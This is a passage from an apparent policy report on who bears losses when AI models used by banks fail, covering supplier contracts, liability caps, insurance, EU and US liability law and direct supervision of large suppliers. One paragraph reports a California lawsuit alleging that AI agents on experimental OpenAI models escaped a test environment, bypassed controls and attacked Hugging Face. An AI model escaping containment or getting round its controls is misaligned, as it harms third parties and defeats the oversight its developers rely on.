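OpenAI offers slightly more. Once a year, a customer can request in writing a copy of the latest independent audit report on OpenAI's security controls. The report is confidential, and the customer may share it only with affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need it. A bank that buys the vendor's tool is none of these, so the vendor would need OpenAI's permission to pass the report on. This may be a small obstacle in practice, but without that permission the bank cannot get from the vendor the one document the vendor has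 a right to receive.

The chain of contracts can also be shorter than it looks. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of its own models on AWS's service, and customers who use them accept Anthropic's terms. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models there. If the vendor picks one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic becomes one of its direct suppliers, and by the trade groups' reasoning the vendor should check Anthropic as well as AWS, though the bank still has a contract only with the vendor.

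### Indemnities and notice

The developers' indemnities do not solve the problem, because they cover a different kind of loss. Anthropic and OpenAI promise to defend customers against claims that the service or its outputs infringe someone's intellectual property. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), this promise does not apply to outputs that a customer has modified or combined with products from elsewhere, and vendors do much of their work this way. AWS's service terms (2026) offer an indemnity for the outputs of a list of Amazon products, which does not include other companies' models. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that AWS added three products to the list in August, all of them its own. A cardholder who lost a valid dispute has no intellectual property claim, so none of these indemnities would help her, the bank or the vendor.

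The vendor's promises to its suppliers are broader. OpenAI requires its customers to cover it against third-party claims related to the applications they build. If a cardholder sued OpenAI over the dispute tool, the vendor would probably have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, and OpenAI's cap on liability does not limit that obligation. AWS requires a similar promise, which extends to disputes between a customer and its own users.

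Notice periods mainly cover model retirement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster retirement. A vendor that relied on Anthropic's minimum could not safely promise the bank 90 days' warning of a forced change. In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) promises at least twelve months' notice before discontinuing a material function of a service, but individual models follow the shorter periods in its lifecycle policy.

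Changes in a model's behaviour get less attention. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI must notify a customer of an update that materially reduces what the service can do, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. The new version in the dispute example was better at most tasks, so it would probably not have triggered this clause.

These terms matter less to the dispute tool than they seem to, because the vendor could have caught the fault without the developer's help, and the bank could have required the necessary tests in its own contract with the vendor. A cascade is necessary when the problem involves something only the developer knows or can change, such as a weakness it found in testing and did not publish. The standard terms give the vendor nothing to pass on in that case.

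### The caps applied to a loss

All three companies cap most of their liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. AWS counts only the fees for the service that caused the loss. The companies also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Anthropic's limits apply even to claims for negligence or a defective product. OpenAI makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

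Such caps are common. The contract-data company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre reported in March 2025 that 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their own liability. Only 33 per cent offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17 per cent of contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation. The figures predate many current contracts and do not include the size of the caps.

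In a hypothetical case, the dispute tool's fault lasts for months and costs the bank $3,000,000 in refunds. The bank pays the vendor $300,000 a year, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The vendor pays the developer $40,000 a year to process this bank's disputes, under the same kind of cap. If every firm recovers the maximum, the bank bears $2,700,000 of the loss, the vendor $260,000, and the developer $40,000.

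| Firm | Pays out | Recovers | Left with | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $3,000,000 | $300,000 | $2,700,000 | 90% |
| Vendor | $300,000 | $40,000 | $260,000 | 8.7% |
| Developer | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 | 1.3% |

The bank recovers a tenth of its loss and would need a cap of five times the annual fee to recover half. The company that released the new version pays about one dollar in every 75.

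Even this is optimistic, because a cap sets only the most that can be recovered. The bank would first have to show that the vendor broke a promise. The vendor would have to show that the developer broke one too, but the developer never promised accurate answers, so the $40,000 could easily be nothing.

If ten banks have the same contract with the vendor and suffer the same loss, the vendor owes $3,000,000, its whole year's income from them, and can recover at most $400,000 from the developer. A small company might not survive that, and the banks would then get less than a tenth. Banks that buy from the same vendor are likely to suffer losses together, because one model update reaches all of them at once.

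The table also assumes that the bank reopens every rejected claim. If it pays only the customers who complain, and they account for a third of the money, the bank refunds $1,000,000 and recovers $300,000 of it from the vendor. The other cardholders lose $2,000,000, and the bank is better off by that amount than if it had looked for them. It therefore has a financial incentive to wait for complaints, and only consumer law and the bank's supervisor give it a reason to look for the others.

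### What insurance covers

Insurance might fill part of the gap, but insurers have become warier of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation. Even without the new exclusions, they would have been of little use to the bank, because the cardholders lost only money.

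Professional liability insurance, also known as errors and omissions cover, is more relevant. It pays when a firm's mistakes cause its customers financial loss, and the vendor may well have a policy. The bank should check whether the insurer has excluded AI from that policy too. This insurance also covers only what the vendor legally owes. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at $300,000, a $5,000,000 policy will still pay the bank no more than $300,000. If the bank accepts a low cap, the insurance mainly protects it against the vendor's bankruptcy.

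The bank's own insurer may argue that refunds are not an insured loss, since the bank owed its customers the money anyway. Some insurers sell separate policies for AI failures. For a tool like this one, the buyer would need to check whether the policy covers a model that worked well at first and got worse after an update.

### Whether the price reflects the risk

Critics of the direct-supplier rule can point to the table. Each firm in it checks its own supplier and collects what its contract allows, but nine-tenths of the loss still falls on the bank or, if the bank is slow to reopen claims, on its customers.

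The usual reply is that the price already reflects this. Anthropic's customers agree that the limits on liability are "an essential basis of the bargain". Suppose the tool has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $3,000,000 loss. That risk costs $60,000 a year on average, which is more than the $40,000 the developer charges. A developer that accepted full liability would have to charge at least $100,000. It would also be guessing at the risk, because it does not know that its model decides card disputes, and it might charge the same to a vendor whose product only drafts internal memos. On this argument, the bank should carry most of the risk because it controls how the tool is used, and the lower price compensates it for doing so.

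This convincingly explains why developers cap their liability, but it is less convincing about what the bank agreed to. A buyer can only weigh a risk that it can estimate, and the bank knows little about the model. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, warns that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems they did not design and have no real insight into. Choosing between suppliers doesn't help much if they offer the same terms, and a vendor that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would still face a twelve-month cap. The trade groups themselves say that banks cannot credibly threaten to leave, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that banks chose these terms freely.

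The reply works better between the bank and its vendor. Many companies can build a dispute tool, and a regional bank may be one of a small vendor's largest customers. It can ask for a higher liability cap, advance notice of model changes and a new test before each change, and it can pay more to get them. If it chooses the cheaper contract, it should bear the result of that business decision. The cardholder had no part in the decision, but if the bank waits for her to complain and she never does, she bears the loss while the bank keeps the savings.

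## The view that the model's developer should answer for its defects

When each firm recovers only what its contracts allow, the developer of a faulty model may pay almost nothing. Supporters of developer liability want it to pay for the damage. The developer trains the model, tests each version and decides when to release it, so it can remove a defect for every customer at once. Having to pay would also give it a strong reason to look for defects before release.

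### The cheapest cost avoider

The argument comes from the economic analysis of accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. A loss should therefore usually fall on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, known as the cheapest cost avoider, even if that party did nothing wrong. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later asked which side is better placed to weigh the cost of an accident against the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer.

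Suppose a developer releases an update with a fault that will cost each of 50 deployers $20,000, or $1,000,000 in all. The developer could find the fault with a $200,000 test. Each deployer could find it with its own $10,000 test, but 50 of those would cost $500,000. The developer can prevent the harm for $300,000 less, so it should bear the loss. Facing a possible $1,000,000 bill, it will pay for the test.

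The deployers would also test if they bore the losses and knew the update was faulty, since a $10,000 test would prevent a $20,000 loss. Usually they know only that it might be faulty. If the chance is 30 per cent, each deployer expects to lose $6,000 and will not spend $10,000 to avoid that. So none of them tests, and together the 50 deployers expect to lose $300,000. A developer that had to cover those losses would still run its $200,000 test. In theory the deployers could each pay the developer $4,000 to run it, but they would have to find one another first, and each would do better by letting the other 49 pay.

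In a second case, the fault appears only with the data of one deployer, a bank that stores delivery addresses in an unusual format. The new version misreads them, which costs the bank $20,000. The bank could find the fault by running a $10,000 test on its own records. The developer has no access to those records and does not know which customer's are unusual, so it would have to collect and test samples from all 50 deployers, at $8,000 each. If the developer were liable, it would pay the $20,000 rather than spend $400,000 on testing, and the fault would still occur. If the bank bears the loss, it will run the test and be $10,000 better off.

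| | Update faulty for all 50 deployers | Fault only with one deployer's data |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if nobody tests | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the developer's test | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of testing by deployers | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Who should bear the loss | Developer | Deployer |

The second result depends on the bank knowing that its records are unusual. If each of the 50 deployers thought it had a one in 50 chance of suffering the loss, each would have an expected loss of $400, and none would pay for a test. Nobody could then prevent the loss at a sensible price, and liability would only determine who paid for it.

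### Keeping both sides careful

The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that when two parties could both reduce a risk, putting the whole loss on one can leave the other with too little reason to take care. If the developer covers every loss, for example, a deployer gains nothing by monitoring the model.

Suppose that even after the developer's test, each deployer expects to lose $2,000 to faults that the test missed. By paying staff $500 to check a sample of decisions, a deployer could halve that loss, for a net saving of $500. But if the developer covers all losses, no deployer will check, and the 50 of them together will waste $25,000. If the deployers bear all losses instead, they will check, but the developer will lose its reason to test.

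An equal split of the loss gives each side only half the benefit of its own care. The deployer would spend $500 on the check and save itself only $500. A better rule makes the developer pay unless the deployer failed to take reasonable precautions. A deployer that skipped the check would then bear the full $2,000, so it would have good reason to spend the $500. The developer would still have a reason to test, since it pays whenever the deployer has been careful.

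In Shavell's analysis, deployers also have reason to keep checking if the developer pays only when it was careless, because they bear the remaining losses. But a developer that tests adequately then pays nothing for the faults its tests miss, however many updates it releases. It might release one every week when one a month would do less damage. Strict liability, which applies without proof of carelessness, makes the developer take those losses into account too.

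Any rule that depends on reasonable precautions needs someone to define them. This is hard for generative AI in American banks because the agencies left the technology out of their guidance on validating models.

Shavell pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a firm unable to pay for the harm it causes takes too little care, since it can lose no more than it owns. A vendor with $500,000 in assets will treat a possible $3,000,000 loss as a $500,000 one. This is an argument for extending liability to the developer, which can usually pay.

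### The revised Product Liability Directive

European law has moved some way towards this view. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier products.

The new directive defines software as a product. According to Recital 13 in its preamble, this is true whether the software runs on the customer's device or over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A component can be intangible, and can be a digital service that the product needs to work. If a vendor builds a product on a foundation model, the vendor would be the product's manufacturer and the model would probably be a component, though courts have not yet ruled on this.

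Someone injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer and from the maker of any component that made it defective. She does not need a contract with either company or proof that either was careless. Where both are liable, she can collect the whole amount from either and leave them to settle their shares. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes her, so the caps in developers' standard terms do not affect her claim. The caps may still affect how much the vendor can recover from the developer, which the directive leaves largely to national law.

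Several provisions suit products that change after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from a software update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer that replaces one version of a hosted model with another would therefore find it hard to rely on this defence.

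The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once an injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can make a similar presumption if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption. These rules could reveal test results that no bank or vendor could get by asking, but only in court and after someone has been hurt.

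A developer, as the maker of a component, is not liable if the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design. It can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Together these provisions come fairly close to the result in the two worked cases, where the developer answers for a fault in the model and the vendor for a fault in what it built around the model.

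The directive's main limit is the kind of damage it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used for work. *Agents IA* (2026), an article from the French AI news site ActuIA, explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The directive's recitals also exclude claims based only on discrimination or a breach of privacy.

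National parliaments had to turn the directive into domestic law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's update on that work, describes the directive as the most sweeping reform of European product liability law in four decades. Progress has been slow, and according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), about a third of the member states had published draft bills by June. Countries may not make the rules stricter or looser except where the directive allows it, so the main differences should be in timing. Timing matters to claimants because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. In a country that is late, someone injured by a product generally cannot rely on the directive against the product's manufacturer.

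### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with oversight, not compensation, which the Product Liability Directive covers. The Act divides duties among the firms in the supply chain, and a firm that breaches its duties can be fined even if nobody has been harmed.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to give firms that plan to build on a model documentation that lets them understand what it can and cannot do, and to keep that documentation up to date. The vendor receives the documentation, but Article 53 gives the bank that buys the finished product no right to see it. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

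Articles 25 and 26 concern "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, these include software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU delayed them because the technical standards that firms need to show compliance were not ready.

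Under Article 25, a downstream firm takes on the much heavier duties of a "provider" if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank would become the provider if it took a vendor's tool for summarising customer letters and used it to decide who could have a loan. The original provider would then have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change of use. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will give. This would help a vendor that currently gets only standard terms, though the article does not set a minimum for what a developer must disclose.

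Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the provider. They must also tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, certain decisions about them. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to it under financial services law.

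The allocation is sensible in principle, because each firm's duties roughly match what it can see. But Articles 25 and 26 would probably not apply to a European version of the card-dispute tool, because card disputes are not on the high-risk list and a refused refund is not a credit score.

### American law on components

American product liability is mostly state law made by judges, and many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under its rule on components, a supplier is liable if the component itself is defective and causes harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective. A company that sells a sound valve is not responsible when a boiler maker fits it in the wrong place, unless the company helped design the boiler.

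A general-purpose model resembles the valve, since its developer sells it for thousands of uses and usually has no part in designing the products built on it. A claimant would therefore have to show either that the model itself was defective, which is difficult when it does well on most tasks, or that the developer was closely involved in the product. The second test discourages developers from helping vendors prevent harm, because a developer that sends engineers to help test a product takes on more legal risk than one that only sells access.

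California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The law therefore covers the developer, the vendor and the deployer. It doesn't create a new right to sue, and it leaves other defences intact, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. A defendant can also still argue that another company in the supply chain was at fault.

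### The court cases so far

Few courts have ruled on a model developer's liability, and the clearest decision concerns a deployer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case because the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

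Moffatt recovered his purely financial loss because the tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as a negligent misstatement by the airline, a type of claim that can cover such losses. Nobody asked who had built the chatbot. The decision does not bind other courts.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that employers using screening software from Workday, a vendor, rejected him for more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed over part of a job they traditionally did themselves, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. This separates Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet, which helps employers sort applicants but does not take over the decision.

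In June 2026 Lin let most of the newer claims proceed as well. According to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026), she applied California law to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

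In its latest filings, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also says that two different companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. On 10 November 2026 it asked the judge to refuse class treatment of the discrimination claims and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. The class-action hearing is scheduled for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

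Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, wrongly describes the company in this case as already "held liable". The court has decided only that the claims can go forward. Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, is more convincing about the limits of agency law. Agency law connects the deployer to the tool acting on its behalf, but it is unclear how it would reach the company whose training choices shaped the tool.

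*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closer to reaching the model's developer. Megan Garcia sued over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. She also sued Google as a component maker, alleging that it had contributed technology to the app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss that claim. She accepted that the complaint described a defective component and substantial participation by Google in building its models into the app. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, a ruling that might have defeated the case.

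The component claim survived a motion to dismiss but never reached a jury, because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. The claim also rested on unusual facts, since Character's founders had worked on such models at Google before starting their company. A developer that only sells access through a standard contract would have a better chance of getting a similar claim dismissed.

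California's case against OpenAI concerns a developer's own conduct. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew what the models could do and tested them without proper containment or oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state seeks court orders, civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, restitution and the surrender of profits. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls and says it is strengthening its safeguards.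 The court has not yet ruled.

The state's complaint makes a version of Calabresi's argument when it argues that businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from an AI company's unsafe experiments. The argument is easy to accept in this case because OpenAI ran the tests, with no vendor or deployer between it and the victim. For the same reason, the case is unlikely to settle who should pay when a vendor builds a faulty product on a released model.

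### The developers' reply

Developers reply that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and that a customer who modifies it breaks the link between the developer's work and the harm. The first point has scholarly support. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system can explain itself. They add that the law does not hold people responsible for every failure of a machine they use, and that responsibility depends largely on the precautions they took against foreseeable risks.

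But the law rarely requires a defendant to have foreseen the exact accident. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, so a system's unpredictability can be part of the foreseeable risk. A developer that sells to banks may never have thought about parcel tracking numbers, but it knows that a new version can handle some evidence worse than the old one, and that customers will use the new version to make decisions about money.

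A developer may foresee a kind of harm without being able to prevent it at low cost. One practical way to tell the two worked cases apart would be to rerun the failed decisions on the new version, using both simpler instructions and other vendors' instructions. If the fault keeps appearing, it is probably in the model, and the developer could have found it once for everyone. If it disappears, the vendor's instructions are probably the cause. The comparison is inexpensive, but it requires the old decisions, the instructions and access to the model, which in most disputes belong to different firms.

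The argument about modification depends on what the vendor did. Under the Product Liability Directive, a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself. Where product safety rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must increase the risk or create a new one. Writing a system prompt should rarely qualify, because developers sell models for customers to instruct. Further training on the vendor's own data is more likely to qualify, especially if the vendor has downloaded the model and the developer can no longer update it. Even a firm whose change qualifies can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part the change did not affect.

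So modification is a good defence only when it caused the fault. Hilbert takes the same approach. He divides a system into layers, from the choice of training goal to monitoring after release, and would grade each firm's responsibility by how specific its choices were and how foreseeable their effects. Developers would answer for a model's basic behaviour and known weaknesses, and the firms that deploy it would answer for its instructions, safeguards and audience. The scheme is attractive, but Hilbert lists four problems that existing law does not solve, including how to set each party's share when many have built a single system and how to prove fault inside an opaque model.

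Blycha and colleagues, who propose a legal registry for AI agents, warn that strict liability could discourage firms from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They are writing about firms that deploy agents, but the problem is worse for developers, because a bad update causes many losses at once, which insurers dislike. A developer might respond by charging more or by refusing to sell for medical or financial uses. Either would be a real drawback, though some of the affected uses would be ones that were profitable only because someone else was paying for the mistakes.

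### The rules applied to the card dispute

The cardholder's claim against her bank rests on Regulation Z, so it does not depend on the developer's liability. A product liability claim against the developer would fail because she has lost only money. American product liability law generally requires injury to a person or damage to property other than the product itself, and the European directive has a similar limit. A wrong refusal also fits poorly with the directive's test for a defect, which is whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. If she sued in California, AB 316 would stop the bank, the vendor and the developer from blaming the AI, but she would still need a legal basis for her claim.

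The result would be different if the fault had injured someone. In Hopkins and colleagues' invented hospital example, a faulty update to transcription software leads another company's model to misjudge which patients have sepsis. A European patient harmed as a result could claim from the company that made the sepsis model, even without a contract with it. She could also claim from the developer of a defective model inside that product, and a contract limiting liability to twelve months' fees would not bind her.

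For the bank, the remaining question is whether the developer should share the cost of the refunds. The fault came from combining a new model version with the vendor's old instructions, so the vendor was probably the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose the vendor could rerun a set of past disputes on the new version for $15,000. Ten banks doing this separately, at $10,000 each, would spend $100,000. The developer would need test cases for every product its customers have built. On these figures, if the vendor can pay, it should bear the loss without a contribution from the developer.

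The case against the developer would be stronger if the weakness were general. If the new version trusted any official-looking number over other evidence, it would also make mistakes with insurance claims, warranty claims and expense reports, and a single test by the developer could protect all of those users. The economic argument would then put the bank's loss on the developer, but the bank would have no good way to recover its money. It has no contract with the developer, the directive does not cover businesses' losses, and American courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss between companies that have never dealt with each other.

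The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive could have helped with such claims. It would have made fault and causation easier to prove under national law, including for financial losses where national law allows them, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament who wants a new approach to liability across the AI supply chain. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers are split over whether to bring the rules back, and quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison works for AI that injures people or damages their homes, but the Product Liability Directive already covers those harms. Losses like the bank's refunds would need the new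 rules.

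## The view that regulators should supervise the large suppliers directly

The bank in the card-dispute example has no contract with the developer and can't use product liability law to recover the money it lost. A regulator can question a company without a contract or an injured claimant. On this view, a public authority should examine the few largest suppliers on behalf of all the firms that depend on them. The position concerns only oversight, so an examiner may find a fault and press a supplier to correct it, but the cardholder still has to get her refund from the bank.

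### One examination for thousands of banks

More than 4,000 banking organisations in the United States must manage supplier risks, according to the trade groups' May 2026 report, and they mostly depend on the same few cloud companies and model developers. If each bank spent 20 hours a year questioning the same cloud host, together they would spend 80,000 hours, the work of about 40 full-time staff. Most would ask similar questions and receive the same standard documents. A small team of examiners could do the job in far less time, and could read internal records that the host does not show customers.

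Dependence on outside AI is already high where regulators have measured it. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026).

A regulator can also combine figures from many banks to detect faults that no single bank could. Suppose a small bank normally sees four successful card-dispute appeals a week, and a new model version raises the number to six. Counts that low vary by about two a week through chance, so nobody at the bank would notice. If 50 such banks use the same model, their total rises from 200 to 300 a week. Chance would explain a difference of only about 14, so the fault would be obvious in the combined figures.

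Banks' lack of bargaining power matters less here too, because a regulator does not have to threaten to take its business elsewhere.

### The Bank Service Company Act

American bank regulators have had a power of this kind since 1962. Under the Bank Service Company Act, when a bank has another company perform certain services for it, a federal agency may regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The services include bookkeeping, accounting, statistical work and "similar functions". Sorting card disputes probably qualifies, but it is less clear that supplying a general-purpose model does.

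The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) describes how the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve use the power. They choose companies by how critical their services are, how many banks they serve, and those banks' total assets. The agencies usually examine a company together, sometimes with state regulators. They typically look at core banking systems, payments, technology infrastructure, mortgage processing and trust services, using a shared handbook on information technology. They then write a report, raise any poor practices with the company in writing, and make the report available to the banks that receive its services under contract. The agencies do not publish a list of the companies they examine, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model developer is among them.

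The banks remain responsible for the outsourced work, as the 2023 guidance makes clear.

Under a separate rule, a service provider must tell its bank customers as soon as possible about a computer-security incident that has disrupted or degraded their services, or is likely to, for four hours or more. A bank must tell its regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours. The faulty update to the dispute tool probably would not count, because the tool stayed online and nobody broke into it.

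### The trade groups' case for a backstop

The Consumer Bankers Association and its three partner groups see the Act as a possible backstop for banks whose largest suppliers refuse reasonable requests. They think the prospect of an examination could change a supplier's behaviour even if none took place. The agencies would only have to state publicly that they were prepared to use the power when refusals became a pattern. The groups call this using the Act as a "carrot", though it sounds more like a threat.

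The groups do not recommend relying on the Act immediately. Participants in their roundtable doubted that the agencies had enough examiners, were unsure which suppliers the Act covers, and thought it would be complicated to examine a large technology company under rules written for banks. It is also unsettled whether an agency could send a company that is not a bank a "matter requiring attention", the formal notice that requires a bank to correct a problem. The groups regard many of these obstacles as questions of priority. If the agencies decide that their legal authority is too narrow, the groups want them to tell Congress.

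The OCC appears to have enough examiners to supervise the large suppliers directly. It had about 2,071 in September 2025, and assigning 20 full time to each of six large suppliers would take about 6 per cent of them. Finding 120 people who can assess a cloud platform or a foundation model would be much harder, since many of its examiners are generalists.

### Findings that few people may read

A bank that receives an examination report on a supplier must treat it as confidential supervisory information, which it generally cannot share without the agency's permission. Roundtable participants said that confidentiality rules can make it harder for banks and suppliers to exchange enough information to assess a risk. The only remedy the trade groups propose is further discussion.

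The rules severely limit the value of "one examination for everyone". A bank still choosing between suppliers is not yet a client of either, so it cannot read the reports when they would help it most. In the dispute example, the bank's contract is with the vendor, so it would probably not receive a report on the host or the developer. Public supervision was supposed to solve this privity problem, but the problem recurs when the regulator distributes its findings.

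Regulators have reasons to keep their reports on suppliers secret. The reports may describe security weaknesses that an attacker could use, and companies tend to be more open with examiners who will not publish what they learn. But a regulator could protect those details and still tell every affected bank that a supplier gives too little warning of model changes.

### The EU's list of critical providers

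The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules on technology risk for banks, insurers and other financial firms. It also lets the EU's banking authority, its insurance and pensions authority, and its securities markets authority supervise critical technology providers directly.

*The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (ESMA, 2025) describes how the authorities chose the first group of critical providers. They collected the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. They then worked with national regulators to assess each provider's importance to the financial system, its role in firms' critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. Providers judged critical could object before the final decision. Because the registers list contracts, this method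 may understate the importance of a developer whose model reaches banks inside other companies' products.

One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each provider. Staff from the EU and national authorities carry it out in Joint Examination Teams, according to Reed Smith's *DORA designation and oversight of critical third party service providers*. They can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and issue recommendations. A provider has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it will not.

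If a provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the authorities can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months. The authorities cannot fine a provider simply for rejecting a recommendation. National regulators have a stronger sanction, which is to order financial firms, as a last resort, to suspend the provider's service or end their contracts with it.

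ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 critical third-party providers. They include the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg, Accenture and several telecoms and data-centre companies. Some of these groups also train models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list.

At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for direct oversight in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime, but the authorities have set no timetable. A company might welcome oversight because dealing with one supervisor is less trouble than answering thousands of questionnaires, and because banks may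 find a supervised supplier easier to approve.

Financial firms keep their own duties under DORA, including those on contracts, continuity plans and incidents.

### The UK's critical third parties

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, has monitored firms' reliance on outside technology providers since 2017. HM Treasury (2024) traces the UK regime to the committee's conclusion in 2021 that this reliance could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw the providers more directly. Parliament created the powers for this oversight in 2023.

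The Treasury decides which providers to designate, usually on the regulators' advice. It may designate a provider only if it believes that a failure or disruption in the provider's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* calls this test narrow. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee the provider jointly. They can make and enforce rules, gather information and investigate. They can also give the provider directions, censure it publicly and restrict its supply of services to financial firms.

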